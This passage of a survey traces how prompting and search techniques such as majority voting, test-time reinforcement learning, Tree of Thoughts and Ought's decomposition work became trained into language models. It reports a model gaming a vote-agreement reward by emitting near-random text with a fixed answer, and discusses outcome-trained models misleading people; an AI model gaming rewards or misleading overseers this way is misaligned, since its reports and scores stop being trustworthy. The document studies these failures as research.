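which is just the answer $a$ that the most attempts share.

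Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three attempts are, which has a probability of

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 \approx 0.68.$$

With 41 attempts, a vote would be right about 90% of the time. But if each attempt had a 40% chance of being right, a vote among five would be right only 32% of the time, because voting favours whichever answer the model is most likely to give.

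Voting works better on word problems than in this example because there are many possible wrong answers. If the wrong votes are spread among them, the right answer can win with far less than half the votes. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. When PaLM always picked its most probable next token, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of its randomly sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations.

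Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that attempt produced only 59.9%. Adjusting the probabilities for the length of each attempt raised the score to 74.1%, no better than a simple vote. In tests on a GPT-3 model, choosing the single most probable attempt also helped much less than voting. Wang and colleagues also found that answers with more agreement between attempts were more likely to be right, so users can treat a split vote as a sign that the result may be wrong.

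Forty runs take far more compute than one, although five or ten gave most of the benefit. The researchers suggested fine-tuning a model on answers chosen by vote so that it would be more accurate in a single run.

### Training on the votes

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this with the same PaLM model later that year in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. (This is Jiaxin Huang, not the Jie Huang who led the 2023 work on self-correction.) They took questions from six training sets, ignored the answers, and had PaLM attempt each question 32 times. They then fine-tuned PaLM on every attempt that ended in the majority answer. STaR had used an answer key to choose its traces, while this method used the vote.

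For example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, then tips 20%. Two of PaLM's attempts gave the correct total, $108. A third forgot the appetizer and gave $96. The researchers kept the first two and threw out the third.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems PaLM solved before and after this training.

| How PaLM answered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 17.9 | 32.2 |
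| One chain of thought | 56.5 | 73.5 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 82.1 |

After training, a single attempt was almost as good as a vote had been before, because the model was now much more likely to give the answer that a vote would have picked. The model also improved by 1 to 10 points on six benchmarks whose questions it had not trained on. Voting among the trained model's answers still added 8.6 points.

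Wrong answers that won the vote stayed in the training data. They did little harm on GSM8K because they usually won with fewer votes than right answers did. A right answer with 30 of 32 votes contributes 30 traces, while a wrong answer that wins with 10 votes contributes only 10.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because they trained the model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. For each question the model makes 64 attempts, and each attempt earns

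$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}],$$

so it gets 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, then updates the model as if $\hat{a}$ were the correct answer. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

In several tests, a single attempt after this training beat a majority vote before it. This is possible because the training takes a new majority vote at every step, so the answers the model trains on improve as the model does. Huang and colleagues collected their votes only once.

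Some of the improvement probably had little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in a benchmark, and its responses averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% and averaged 624 tokens. A maths model that fails three quarters of the easiest problems is probably rambling or not stating its answer clearly, and rewarding agreement would discourage both.

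### When a wrong majority teaches errors

Attempts by one model share its misconceptions, so their errors are not independent, although the calculation at the start assumed they were. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most common answer may be a systematic mistake. Training then makes that mistake more common.

Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong majority answers are less harmful than they sound. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the majority answer, so they correctly earned no reward.

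The 92% is less reassuring than it looks, as a small example shows. Suppose the right answer to a question is 70. Out of ten attempts, one gives 70, two give 36, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The majority answer is 36. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, because those seven attempts are wrong and get 0. But GRPO gives the two attempts that answered 36 an $A_i$ of +2 and the rest −0.5, including the only right one, so training on this question pushes the model towards 36 and away from 70. The model can still improve overall by learning better habits on questions where the majority is right.

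*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small models on individual problems during this kind of training. Before training, the models could reliably solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mainly made them more consistent. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch and got worse on 21.6%.

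The overall score can hide this. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on 500 maths problems, yet it got worse on more than half of them. On the problems it ended up failing, the right answer won the vote at about 58% of the steps early in training and almost never in the last third. Once a wrong answer had more than half the votes, each update made that answer more common, and the model seldom recovered. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems because its majority answers were usually right from the start.

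Training on votes for too long can also ruin a model. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 attempts. When they trained it on two sets of competition problems, it did about as well on new tests as a model trained with the correct answers. When they trained it on a third, larger set, its test score rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward jumped. The model had started writing near-random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earned the maximum reward because the reward depended only on whether the answers agreed, not on whether they were right. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when its score peaks.

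Researchers have also tried to fix problems with voting. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes while the majority is still changing, and often skip updates on problems where a disputed answer has suddenly become dominant. These two changes and a third cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the attempts, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. All these methods need answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which excludes most writing and open-ended advice. *Semantic Voting* (2025) calls this requirement a strict limit on majority voting.

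Training with a real answer key avoids the problem of wrong majorities, and voting can still help afterwards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and a vote among 16 attempts raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, removing two fifths of its errors. The model makes each new attempt without the earlier ones in context, so their mistakes don't influence it, as they can when R1-Zero checks its work within a single attempt.

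### Tree of Thoughts

Voting compares finished answers, so it helps little on problems where almost every attempt goes wrong near the start. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that compares unfinished answers. It treats a problem as a tree with the question at the root. Each branch adds one step of reasoning, and a search program decides which branches to extend.

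Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the scaffold works like this:

1. It prompts GPT-4 to suggest possible first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. For each suggestion, it asks GPT-4 whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the allowed ratings. It asks three times and combines the ratings.
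3. It keeps the five best suggestions and drops the rest. A good evaluator would drop 10, 13 and 13, because no combination of them makes 24.
4. It repeats this for the second and third steps. From 4, 4 and 10, GPT-4 can suggest 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24.
5. It prompts GPT-4 to write the best branch as one equation, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The table gives the percentage of 100 fairly hard games that GPT-4 solved with each method.

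| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | 7.3 |
| One chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Up to ten revisions, with a signal when the answer is wrong | 27 |
| 100 chains, counted as solved if any is right | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one branch per step | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five | 74 |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first step. A chain that begins with 4 + 9 can't reach 24, whatever steps follow. Tree search helps because the model checks where a first step leads before committing to it. Even when the search kept only one branch, and so couldn't go back to another, choosing among suggested steps raised the success rate from 4% to 45%.

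The search cost about 74 cents per game, about 150 times as much as a single chain of thought, which cost about half a cent. Sampling 100 chains cost 47 cents, and this is the most useful comparison because a simple program can check whether any of the resulting equations makes 24. The tree search cost about 1.6 times as much as the 100 chains and solved about 1.5 times as many games.

GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games with the same scaffold. When GPT-4 suggested the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64%, but 31% with the roles reversed. So the search depended more on good suggestions than on good ratings.

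On small crosswords, the scaffold followed one promising line of answers until a remaining clue seemed impossible, then went back and tried another. It got 60% of the words right with backtracking and 20% without it. On GSM8K, where the first step seldom rules out a correct answer, a simple version of tree search scored 90% on 100 problems, compared with 86% for chain of thought.

People had to decide how to divide each kind of problem into steps, how many branches to keep and when to give up on one. Yao and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning models on this sort of decision might make them better problem solvers.

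### Training on a search's choices or on its written log

Developers can train a model to imitate the choices a search produces, or to write out the search itself.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned from the moves its own search chose. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Monte Carlo tree search used both to explore possible continuations, spending most of its time on the promising ones. The search usually found a better move than the network had suggested. Training then brought the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to imitate.

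AlphaGo Zero's network learned to do much of what its search did, but far from all of it. Silver and colleagues, who built the program, rated it 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 for the network alone. A lead of only 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven.

Two projects in 2024 trained models on written search logs instead. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) reviews both. For Searchformer, Lehnert and colleagues ran a standard route-finding algorithm called A* on mazes and logged each position it considered, along with the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. They trained one set of models to write the log followed by the final route, and another to write only the route. The two sets did about equally well on small mazes, but as the mazes grew, the models that wrote the log did better than those that didn't.

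Stream of Search, by Gandhi and colleagues, trained a small model to play Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with other numbers and targets. The training data were searches written as text, including the wrong turns. Xiang and colleagues found that the model's success rate rose steadily with each doubling of the number of tokens it could write.

The earlier game shows how a single text can do some of a tree's work. The model could write:

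> 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13. 13 + 13 − 10 = 16, which isn't 24, and nothing else here looks better. I'll go back to 4, 9, 10 and 13. 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

The Tree of Thoughts scaffold stores the tree in software and calls the model again for each suggestion and rating. In this text, "nothing else here looks better" is the rating, and writing out the four original numbers returns the model to the root. The model can start again from those numbers because it continues from whatever is in its context, which also includes its earlier attempt with 4 + 9.

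Searching within one long attempt also has disadvantages. The model can explore only one branch at a time, and every failed branch uses up part of its context window. A scaffold can delete failed branches, but here they stay in the context and may influence what the model tries next.

Small experiments suggest that training data can teach models to go back and correct their mistakes. Tian Ye and others (2024) inserted wrong steps into solutions to maths problems, and followed each wrong step with a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. A model with 124 million parameters solved 94% of hard problems after training on solutions with many such mistakes, compared with 78% after training on solutions with none.

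Larger models showed smaller gains. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write several complete solutions in a row and stop when it had a good one. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, averaging 5.84 at the hardest level and 2.45 at the easiest. Its accuracy rose by only 2%, however, and they attribute the small gain to a mismatch between this fine-tuning and the model's earlier training.

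### Did o1 search a tree?

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, many observers guessed that it ran some kind of tree search. OpenAI had a team working on search, and its charts showed accuracy rising with the computation used per question, as it would if the system could explore more branches. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, first guessed that o1 generated several candidates for each step and used a verifier to choose among them.

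By December Lambert was arguing the opposite. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he proposed that o1 wrote one long chain of thought, and that ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers had taught it to correct itself. OpenAI could have produced the charts without search by running the model many times, sorting the responses by length and plotting the accuracy of each group. He also had some evidence from his own team, whose model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" when they ran similar training for longer than usual.

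This was an outsider's inference, and other outsiders interpreted the evidence differently. Xiang and colleagues studied the example chains of thought that OpenAI had published. They found abrupt changes of direction, returns to earlier points and repeated steps, much like the text they got by writing out a tree search. They suspected that OpenAI had included written-out searches in o1's training data, but they did not think o1 ran a tree search while answering.

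Producing such data is expensive. In one experiment, Monte Carlo tree search with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used up to 20 million tokens on a single problem, cost about $100, and took up to half an hour. The resulting log also contained far too much backtracking and repetition. A search that always extended the most promising branch produced a cleaner log.

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in its work on R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's development, gives two reasons, including the number of possible branches. A typical chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point in the tree, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

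The other reason was that DeepSeek couldn't easily train a model to judge unfinished solutions. AlphaGo Zero relied on such a judge, which improved with every round of training. Without a reliable judge, a search can't produce better examples than the model already writes, so training on them doesn't improve the model.

R1-Zero is the best test of the competing ideas about o1, because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. DeepSeek used no tree search or search logs in the reinforcement learning, and the model still learned to try other approaches. That supports Lambert's argument that reinforcement learning is enough. It also makes the backtracking in o1's published reasoning weak evidence that OpenAI trained o1 on search logs, though OpenAI may still have done so.

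It also makes this the least direct case of absorption so far. Developers turned ReAct traces and revised drafts into training data, but DeepSeek did not train R1-Zero on traces from Tree of Thoughts or any other search. The model's pretraining data may, however, have included text in which people backtrack in a similar way.

### Trained parallel thinking

A model that searches in one long text explores branches one at a time, so researchers have also trained models to explore several at once. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), Pan, Li and colleagues extended Stream of Search so that the model could start several copies of itself partway through a problem. Each copy explores one part of the search in its own context and returns a short message. The original model then continues with only those messages added to its context. They first trained the model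 on examples from a search program, then used reinforcement learning, which led it to start more copies.

They tested it on Countdown, so the results can be compared directly with searching in a single text. With a context limit of about 4,000 tokens, the parallel model solved 83.4% of problems and the single-text model 60.0%. That comparison favours the parallel model, because each copy gets its own context. When both could use about 20,000 tokens in total, the parallel model still led by 80.1% to 66.6%, which suggests that searching in a single text does not fully replace tree search, at least on this game.

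The model decides when and how to divide the work, which people had to specify in Tree of Thoughts. Software still has to run the copies and pass messages between them. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to direct sub-agents as described in an earlier section, divides research and other long tasks in a similar way. Google describes Deep Think, its reasoning mode for Gemini, as exploring many ideas at the same time and combining them before it answers. Google says it used reinforcement learning to encourage this, but has published few details.

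### Tree search inside reinforcement learning

Some researchers have returned to Monte Carlo tree search to find better training examples. Tree search can try many continuations from the promising beginning of one attempt, which may produce a success on problems where separate attempts all fail and GRPO gets no training signal.

*DeepSearch* (2025) puts such a tree search inside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It reduces the number of branches by splitting the text every 256 tokens instead of at every token. An attempt can have up to 16,384 tokens, so the tree is at most 64 steps deep. *DeepSearch* also tested steps of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Longer steps left fewer places to branch, which made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

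Guan and colleagues used tree search to train the kind of judge that DeepSeek had found difficult to train. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026), they used repeated rounds of Monte Carlo tree search to train a model to compare reasoning steps, without needing an exact score for each step.

These methods are still uncommon. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO, dominate language model training. They list tree search as one of several ways to make a model explore, alongside simpler ones such as choosing tokens more randomly or ordering the training problems by difficulty.

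## Ought and Elicit: a research assistant meant to favour careful reasoning

AlphaGo Zero's search improved on its network's moves, and the network then learned to imitate the search. That loop works because a game of Go has a winner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a similar loop for questions that have no such check, such as which of two transit systems a city should build. In his plan, a scaffold would split hard questions into smaller ones, and the model would then learn to imitate the scaffold's answers. The nonprofit research organisation Ought tested whether people could split up hard questions this way, and later built a research assistant called Elicit on related ideas.

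### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the method iterated amplification. A person $H$ receives a question and splits it into subquestions. Copies of a model $X$ answer these, and $H$ combines their answers. The paper calls the person and the copies together $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. A developer then trains $X$ to give the combined answers directly, and $H$ uses the improved $X$ to help with harder questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic version as repeatedly training a model to imitate the amplified version of itself.

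The motive was safety. It might take ten years to find out whether a transit system was a good choice, so developers would probably train a model on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. A capable model could then raise its score by misleading them. In iterated amplification, the model is supposed to learn what counts as a good answer from the way the person combines the parts, without anyone writing down a measure of success.

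Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks. In one, the model sees a rule $\sigma$ for rearranging 64 items and has to work out where item $x$ ends up after the rule has been applied many times. The question splits neatly in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big).$$

To find an item's position after eight rearrangements, $H$ asks $X$ where it is after four, and then where an item in that position would be after four more. Once $X$ has learned to answer questions about eight rearrangements directly, $H$ can use it to answer questions about sixteen.

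On all five tasks the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of questions with answers. But the researchers used a hand-written program as $H$ and chose tasks that they knew how to split exactly. The loop was stable under those conditions, though the researchers acknowledge that the experiment couldn't show whether people can split up real problems.

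Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the trained model may solve the task in a completely different way. Discarding it makes the model more efficient, because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often a slow way to solve it. It also means nobody can read the steps afterwards.

### Splitting problems among people

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts, with no worker having to understand the whole. Ought first studied it with human participants because language models were still too weak. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Each worked for only a few minutes before passing a shared document of notes to the next person.

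It went badly. A participant told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that people spent their few minutes trying to catch up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

Wentworth used this story in August 2022 in a deliberately one-sided attack on factorisation as a safety strategy. Companies divide up intellectual work every day and have strong financial reasons to do it well, but Wentworth thinks they mostly do it poorly, even when everyone means well. For example, a lawyer and a business owner working together will usually write a worse contract than a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But a safety strategy would have to split nearly every subproblem, and a single one that people can't split could ruin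 the result.

Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that the relay would fail, guessing that a harder puzzle would take it more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. Shah still thought Wentworth was relying too much on the example of human organisations. Copies of one model could share a single goal, Shah argued, and people could work out one elaborate way for the copies to cooperate and reuse it for all of them. Amplification could also grow larger than any organisation. With two subquestions per question, a hundred rounds would approximate a team of $2^{100}$ workers. Wentworth accepted the point about reusable methods but not the one about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

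An engineer who commented on the same post described what may be the deeper difficulty. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail. In the engineer's experience, the ten succeed by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both would notice.

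Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, replied that people could trade examples for and against factorisation forever, and that she was more interested in how the field could learn from results, for instance by registering predictions in advance. Wentworth answered that existing organisations provide far more evidence, far more cheaply, than any new experiment could. The relay was a harsh test because participants had very little time and no chance to develop a shared method. Shah recalled that Ought had deliberately looked for the hardest cases. By 2022 Ought had moved on to splitting tasks among calls to a language model. One of its founders described this as a natural continuation of the work with people.

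### The case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Byun explained the reasoning behind this work for Ought in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022. It distinguishes outcome-based systems, which are trained as a whole on their final results, from process-based systems, which consist of steps that people can understand and supervise separately. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they couldn't test it on earlier launches of the same telescope.

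Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to prefer process to outcomes. The first, which they call differential capabilities, concerns which abilities AI gains first. Outcome-based training will make AI good at tasks whose results are easy to collect, such as keeping someone watching a video or changing someone's mind in a short conversation. Nobody can collect enough results on the thirty-year effects of a policy, so they argued that AI will have to follow a good process if it is to help with forecasting, governance or alignment research. The second reason is that a system trained on results has an incentive to game the measure of those results, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

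Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure in the other direction, because a developer who starts with meaningful steps can nearly always improve a chosen score by training them all together, and the steps then gradually lose their separate meanings. They hoped that an advanced process-based system could resist this by having one component reject any change that blurred another component's role. A commenter asked why the people running the system would include such a component when they would be under pressure to improve results. Someone replied that they would also worry about how a system trained only on results would behave in unfamiliar situations. Another reader doubted the safety argument and thought a model trained for a known goal might be easier to predict than a process made of thousands of lines of code.

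So far, the prediction of pressure towards outcomes has been more accurate. R1-Zero writes its reasoning in words, as Ought would have wanted, but DeepSeek's rewards did not depend on the content of that reasoning.

Process supervision is also hard to combine with iterated amplification, because the finished model has no visible steps to supervise. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example of a search engine suggests a compromise. A developer would split the judgement of a web page into subquestions, such as whether the writer is an expert, and train a small network to answer each one. The networks would learn to do the work within each step, but ordinary software would still connect the steps, and people could inspect those connections.

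### What Ought hoped Elicit would favour

Elicit was Ought's attempt to build a useful product this way. Ought's *Elicit* described the assistant in April 2022 as combining about ten subtasks for reviewing scientific literature. It ranked papers by how well they might answer a question, summarised each abstract in a sentence, picked out details such as the number of participants, and looked for later papers that criticised the methods. Users could mark the papers they found useful, and Elicit then searched everything those papers cited and everything that cited them. Researchers often do this search by hand, according to a chapter published by the OECD.

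Ought planned to have Elicit devise some procedures itself. If a researcher asked how caffeine affects longevity, Elicit might propose to find the 1,000 most relevant papers, keep those published after 2015, select the randomised trials, and drop any that had fewer than 100 participants or did not study humans. The researcher could change this plan before Elicit carried it out and inspect each step afterwards.

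Elicit's one-sentence summaries, like the techniques in earlier sections, began with prompting and later relied on training. Elicit originally showed GPT-3 a few examples in the prompt, and the summaries were often irrelevant or unsupported by the abstract. Fine-tuning GPT-3 made them more relevant but at first led to more invented claims. Better training data eventually reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which Ought still considered unacceptable.

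Ought assumed that AI's abilities would grow anyway and wanted to "channel this growth toward good reasoning", so that AI would help more with planning and long-term forecasting than with persuasion or military robotics. Its mission was to automate open-ended reasoning, and under its roadmap, Elicit would help from 2025 with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions. That is very close to general capability, so Ought's argument depends on whether Elicit helped careful work more than it helped everything else.

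One early user found Elicit far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, because much alignment research appears on forums that it didn't search. Others asked about people who want evidence for only one side of an argument. Ought replied in August 2022 that it wanted to make good reasoning easier than one-sided searching, which should help people who search that way by accident. Ought said Elicit might give those who do it on purpose a slight, temporary advantage, but similar tools would soon be just as useful to them, and better tools would also make misleading arguments easier to expose.

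In 2022, Ought had little evidence about whether Elicit improved people's reasoning. It considered running a randomised trial to test this, but could report only that about 1,500 people used Elicit each month and that 45% of those who answered a survey said they would be very disappointed to lose it.

### Iterated decomposition

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested Ought's approach on questions about research papers. They began with the method Elicit already used, in which one model chose the most relevant paragraph and GPT-3 answered from it. They compared the answers with correct ones, used the traces to find which step had failed, improved that step and repeated the process. To do this they built ICE, an open-source program that shows the input and output of every model call.

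The first task was to determine whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to name the experiments in a paper and the groups in each, and to describe how well participants kept to their treatment. The third was to answer questions about language-processing papers, using the best method from the second task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test cases not used in development.

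| Question | Cases | Elicit's existing method | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71 | 98 |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25 | 65 |
| Which experiments were there? | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Which groups were there? | 50 | 55 | 86 |
| Did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53 | 70 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38 | 69 |

Step-by-step reasoning explains only part of these large improvements. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the researchers combined two methods. The first followed the way they read a trial themselves, by listing the groups, describing each, and asking whether any received a placebo. The second asked the same question about every paragraph and pooled the answers. The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from the second method. A simple program that searched for words like "placebo" and "open-label"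 scored 94%, close to the decomposition's 98%, but it was much worse at describing the placebo, scoring 10% against 65%.

On the other tasks, the main problem was finding the right passages. Most of the wrong answers that Elicit's old method gave to the treatment question were that the answer was not mentioned, when it was in the paper. To find more of the relevant passages, Reppert and colleagues measured how likely GPT-3 was to reply "not mentioned" for each paragraph, and kept the paragraphs where that reply was unlikely. The share of relevant paragraphs they found rose from 9% to 76%, and correct answers rose from 53% to 61%. Adding worked examples by experts to the prompt raised the score to 70%, mostly by showing the model how much detail to give.

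A further step that removed redundant paragraphs lowered the score on the treatment question from 61% to 54%, as did one that added missing context to each paragraph. The researchers also fine-tuned small models to choose paragraphs. This worked well, but they preferred the prompt because fine-tuning needed training data and was harder to interpret.

Ought thought process supervision mattered most when no correct answers were available, as with thirty-year forecasts. The study did not test this situation, because the researchers always had the correct answers when deciding which steps to fix. Reppert and colleagues predicted that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance if its tools did not improve. They listed distillation as one way to make complex decompositions efficient enough to compete. However, distilling a whole decomposition into one model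 would remove the visible steps that made it attractive for safety.

### Demski's narrower target

In 2024 the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed training models to help with safety research, a narrower skill than Ought had chosen. Safety researchers would use language models in their own work and give feedback on the results, and developers would train the models on that feedback. The project would keep checking that the models were improving at this skill in particular. Demski also suggested building better tools for giving feedback, and training models to translate parts of a researcher's argument into a formal language so that a proof-checking program could verify them.

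A commenter objected that people planning data centres or working on reinforcement learning would also like an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. The commenter thought the plan amounted to building very generally useful AI and hoping that the right people used it first. Demski thought this described plans to automate safety research better than it described training on researchers' feedback. Demski accepted that the feedback tools could serve any field, but thought they would only slightly worsen the existing problem of stopping models from helping with dangerous work. Demski conceded that the objection did seem to apply to formal proofs.

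Whether the objection applies to the main proposal depends on what the feedback teaches the model. Knowing which alignment arguments have already failed is of little use outside safety research, but a safety researcher who corrects a model's experimental code teaches it a skill that any machine learning researcher could use.

### Elicit after Ought

Ought (2023) announced in September that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation, and that most of its staff had moved there. Christiano was among the board members who approved the sale. Ought kept a stake in the new company and expected to do very little for the next few years. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 monthly users.

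By 2026 the product had grown well beyond literature review. According to Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making*, users can search 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, or have a research agent gather evidence and produce reports, calculations and slides. The system cites a sentence in the source for each claim it generates, which preserves some of the checkability Ought wanted. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes skills that let a team save and reuse its way of answering a question. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes scheduled tasks, such as updating a summary of cancer therapies every Monday.

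Evidence on Elicit's accuracy is mixed. In the company's own test on a biomedical benchmark, Elicit's first 50 results contained 60.3% of the relevant papers, against 40.3% for the best of four general search services (Prasad, 2026, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*). According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects outside evaluations, Elicit finds fewer of the relevant studies than completed systematic reviews do, but a larger share of what it finds is relevant. Repeated searches have also given different results, and people still need to check the data it extracts.

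### Influence and resemblance

Deep research agents from the large AI companies now do much of what Ought planned for Elicit. They break a question into parts, search, read, and write a report with citations. This resemblance is weak evidence of Ought's influence, because Elicit's workflow was modelled on the systematic review, which scientists had established long before, and OpenAI's WebGPT was already answering questions from the web by 2021. The reinforcement learning behind deep research is also much closer to the outcome-based approach that Ought warned about.

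The available sources mostly show other researchers influencing Ought, rather than the reverse. Stuhlmüller and Byun credit their main ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, who compared process and outcome supervision at DeepMind. Reppert and colleagues thank Uesato, Jan Leike and Harrison Chase for advice on what to include in their paper. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, and Chase created the popular scaffolding library LangChain. So people who built models and scaffolds knew about Ought's work, but this doesn't show that they used it, and LangChain already existed when the paper came out. Neither Ought nor Elicit reports that another developer trained a general model on Elicit's traces.

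Elicit's one direct connection to general agents began in 2026, when it started offering its search to other developers' software, including through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A general agent can now use part of Elicit's workflow without having been trained to reproduce it.

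## Which procedures can be trained in and which stay outside

Elicit's search has stayed outside the models that use it. For most techniques in the earlier sections, part of the procedure is now in the model's weights and part is still in software.

| Technique | External form | Trained form | Training signal | What still works better outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples or one sentence in the prompt | A long chain of thought, written without being asked for | Right final answers | Very little |
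| Tool use | A loop with examples of thoughts and actions | The model chooses which tool to call, when and how | Successful runs | Running the tools |
| Compaction | A long prompt describing a good summary | Short summaries in the model's own style | The result of the whole run | Tracking the length of the context and storing the plan |
| Delegation | Sub-agents with roles chosen by people | The model creates sub-agents and gives them instructions | The final result, plus temporary rewards for delegating | Running sub-agents at the same time in separate contexts |
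| Making replies less harmful | Prompts to criticise and revise a draft | A first reply like the revised one | Revised replies as examples | Very little |
| Correcting reasoning | A prompt to look for errors | Checking within one chain of thought | Right answers, or a trained verifier for proofs | Repeated separate checks of hard proofs |
| Voting | Dozens of separate attempts | A higher chance of giving the majority answer in one attempt | Agreement with the majority | Another vote, which still adds accuracy |
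| Tree search | Software that stores branches and rates them | Trying and dropping approaches in one text | Right answers, and occasionally search logs | Exploring branches separately |
| Splitting up research questions | Elicit's fixed steps | Deep research agents do similar work, with no known use of Elicit's traces | Success on whole browsing tasks | Steps that people can inspect one at a time |

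In most of these cases, the model has learned to make the decisions, such as when to search or what to keep in a summary, and software still carries them out. The step-by-step prompt and the critique loop for harmful replies were trained in almost entirely, because both involved only text from the model.

### What makes a procedure easy to absorb

Developers can most easily train in procedures that consist of writing, because a model can learn to write a thought, a search query, a summary or a message to a sub-agent. But a majority vote works because the attempts are independent, and a single text can't reproduce that independence. This is why voting still helped PaLM after it had trained on the results of its own votes.

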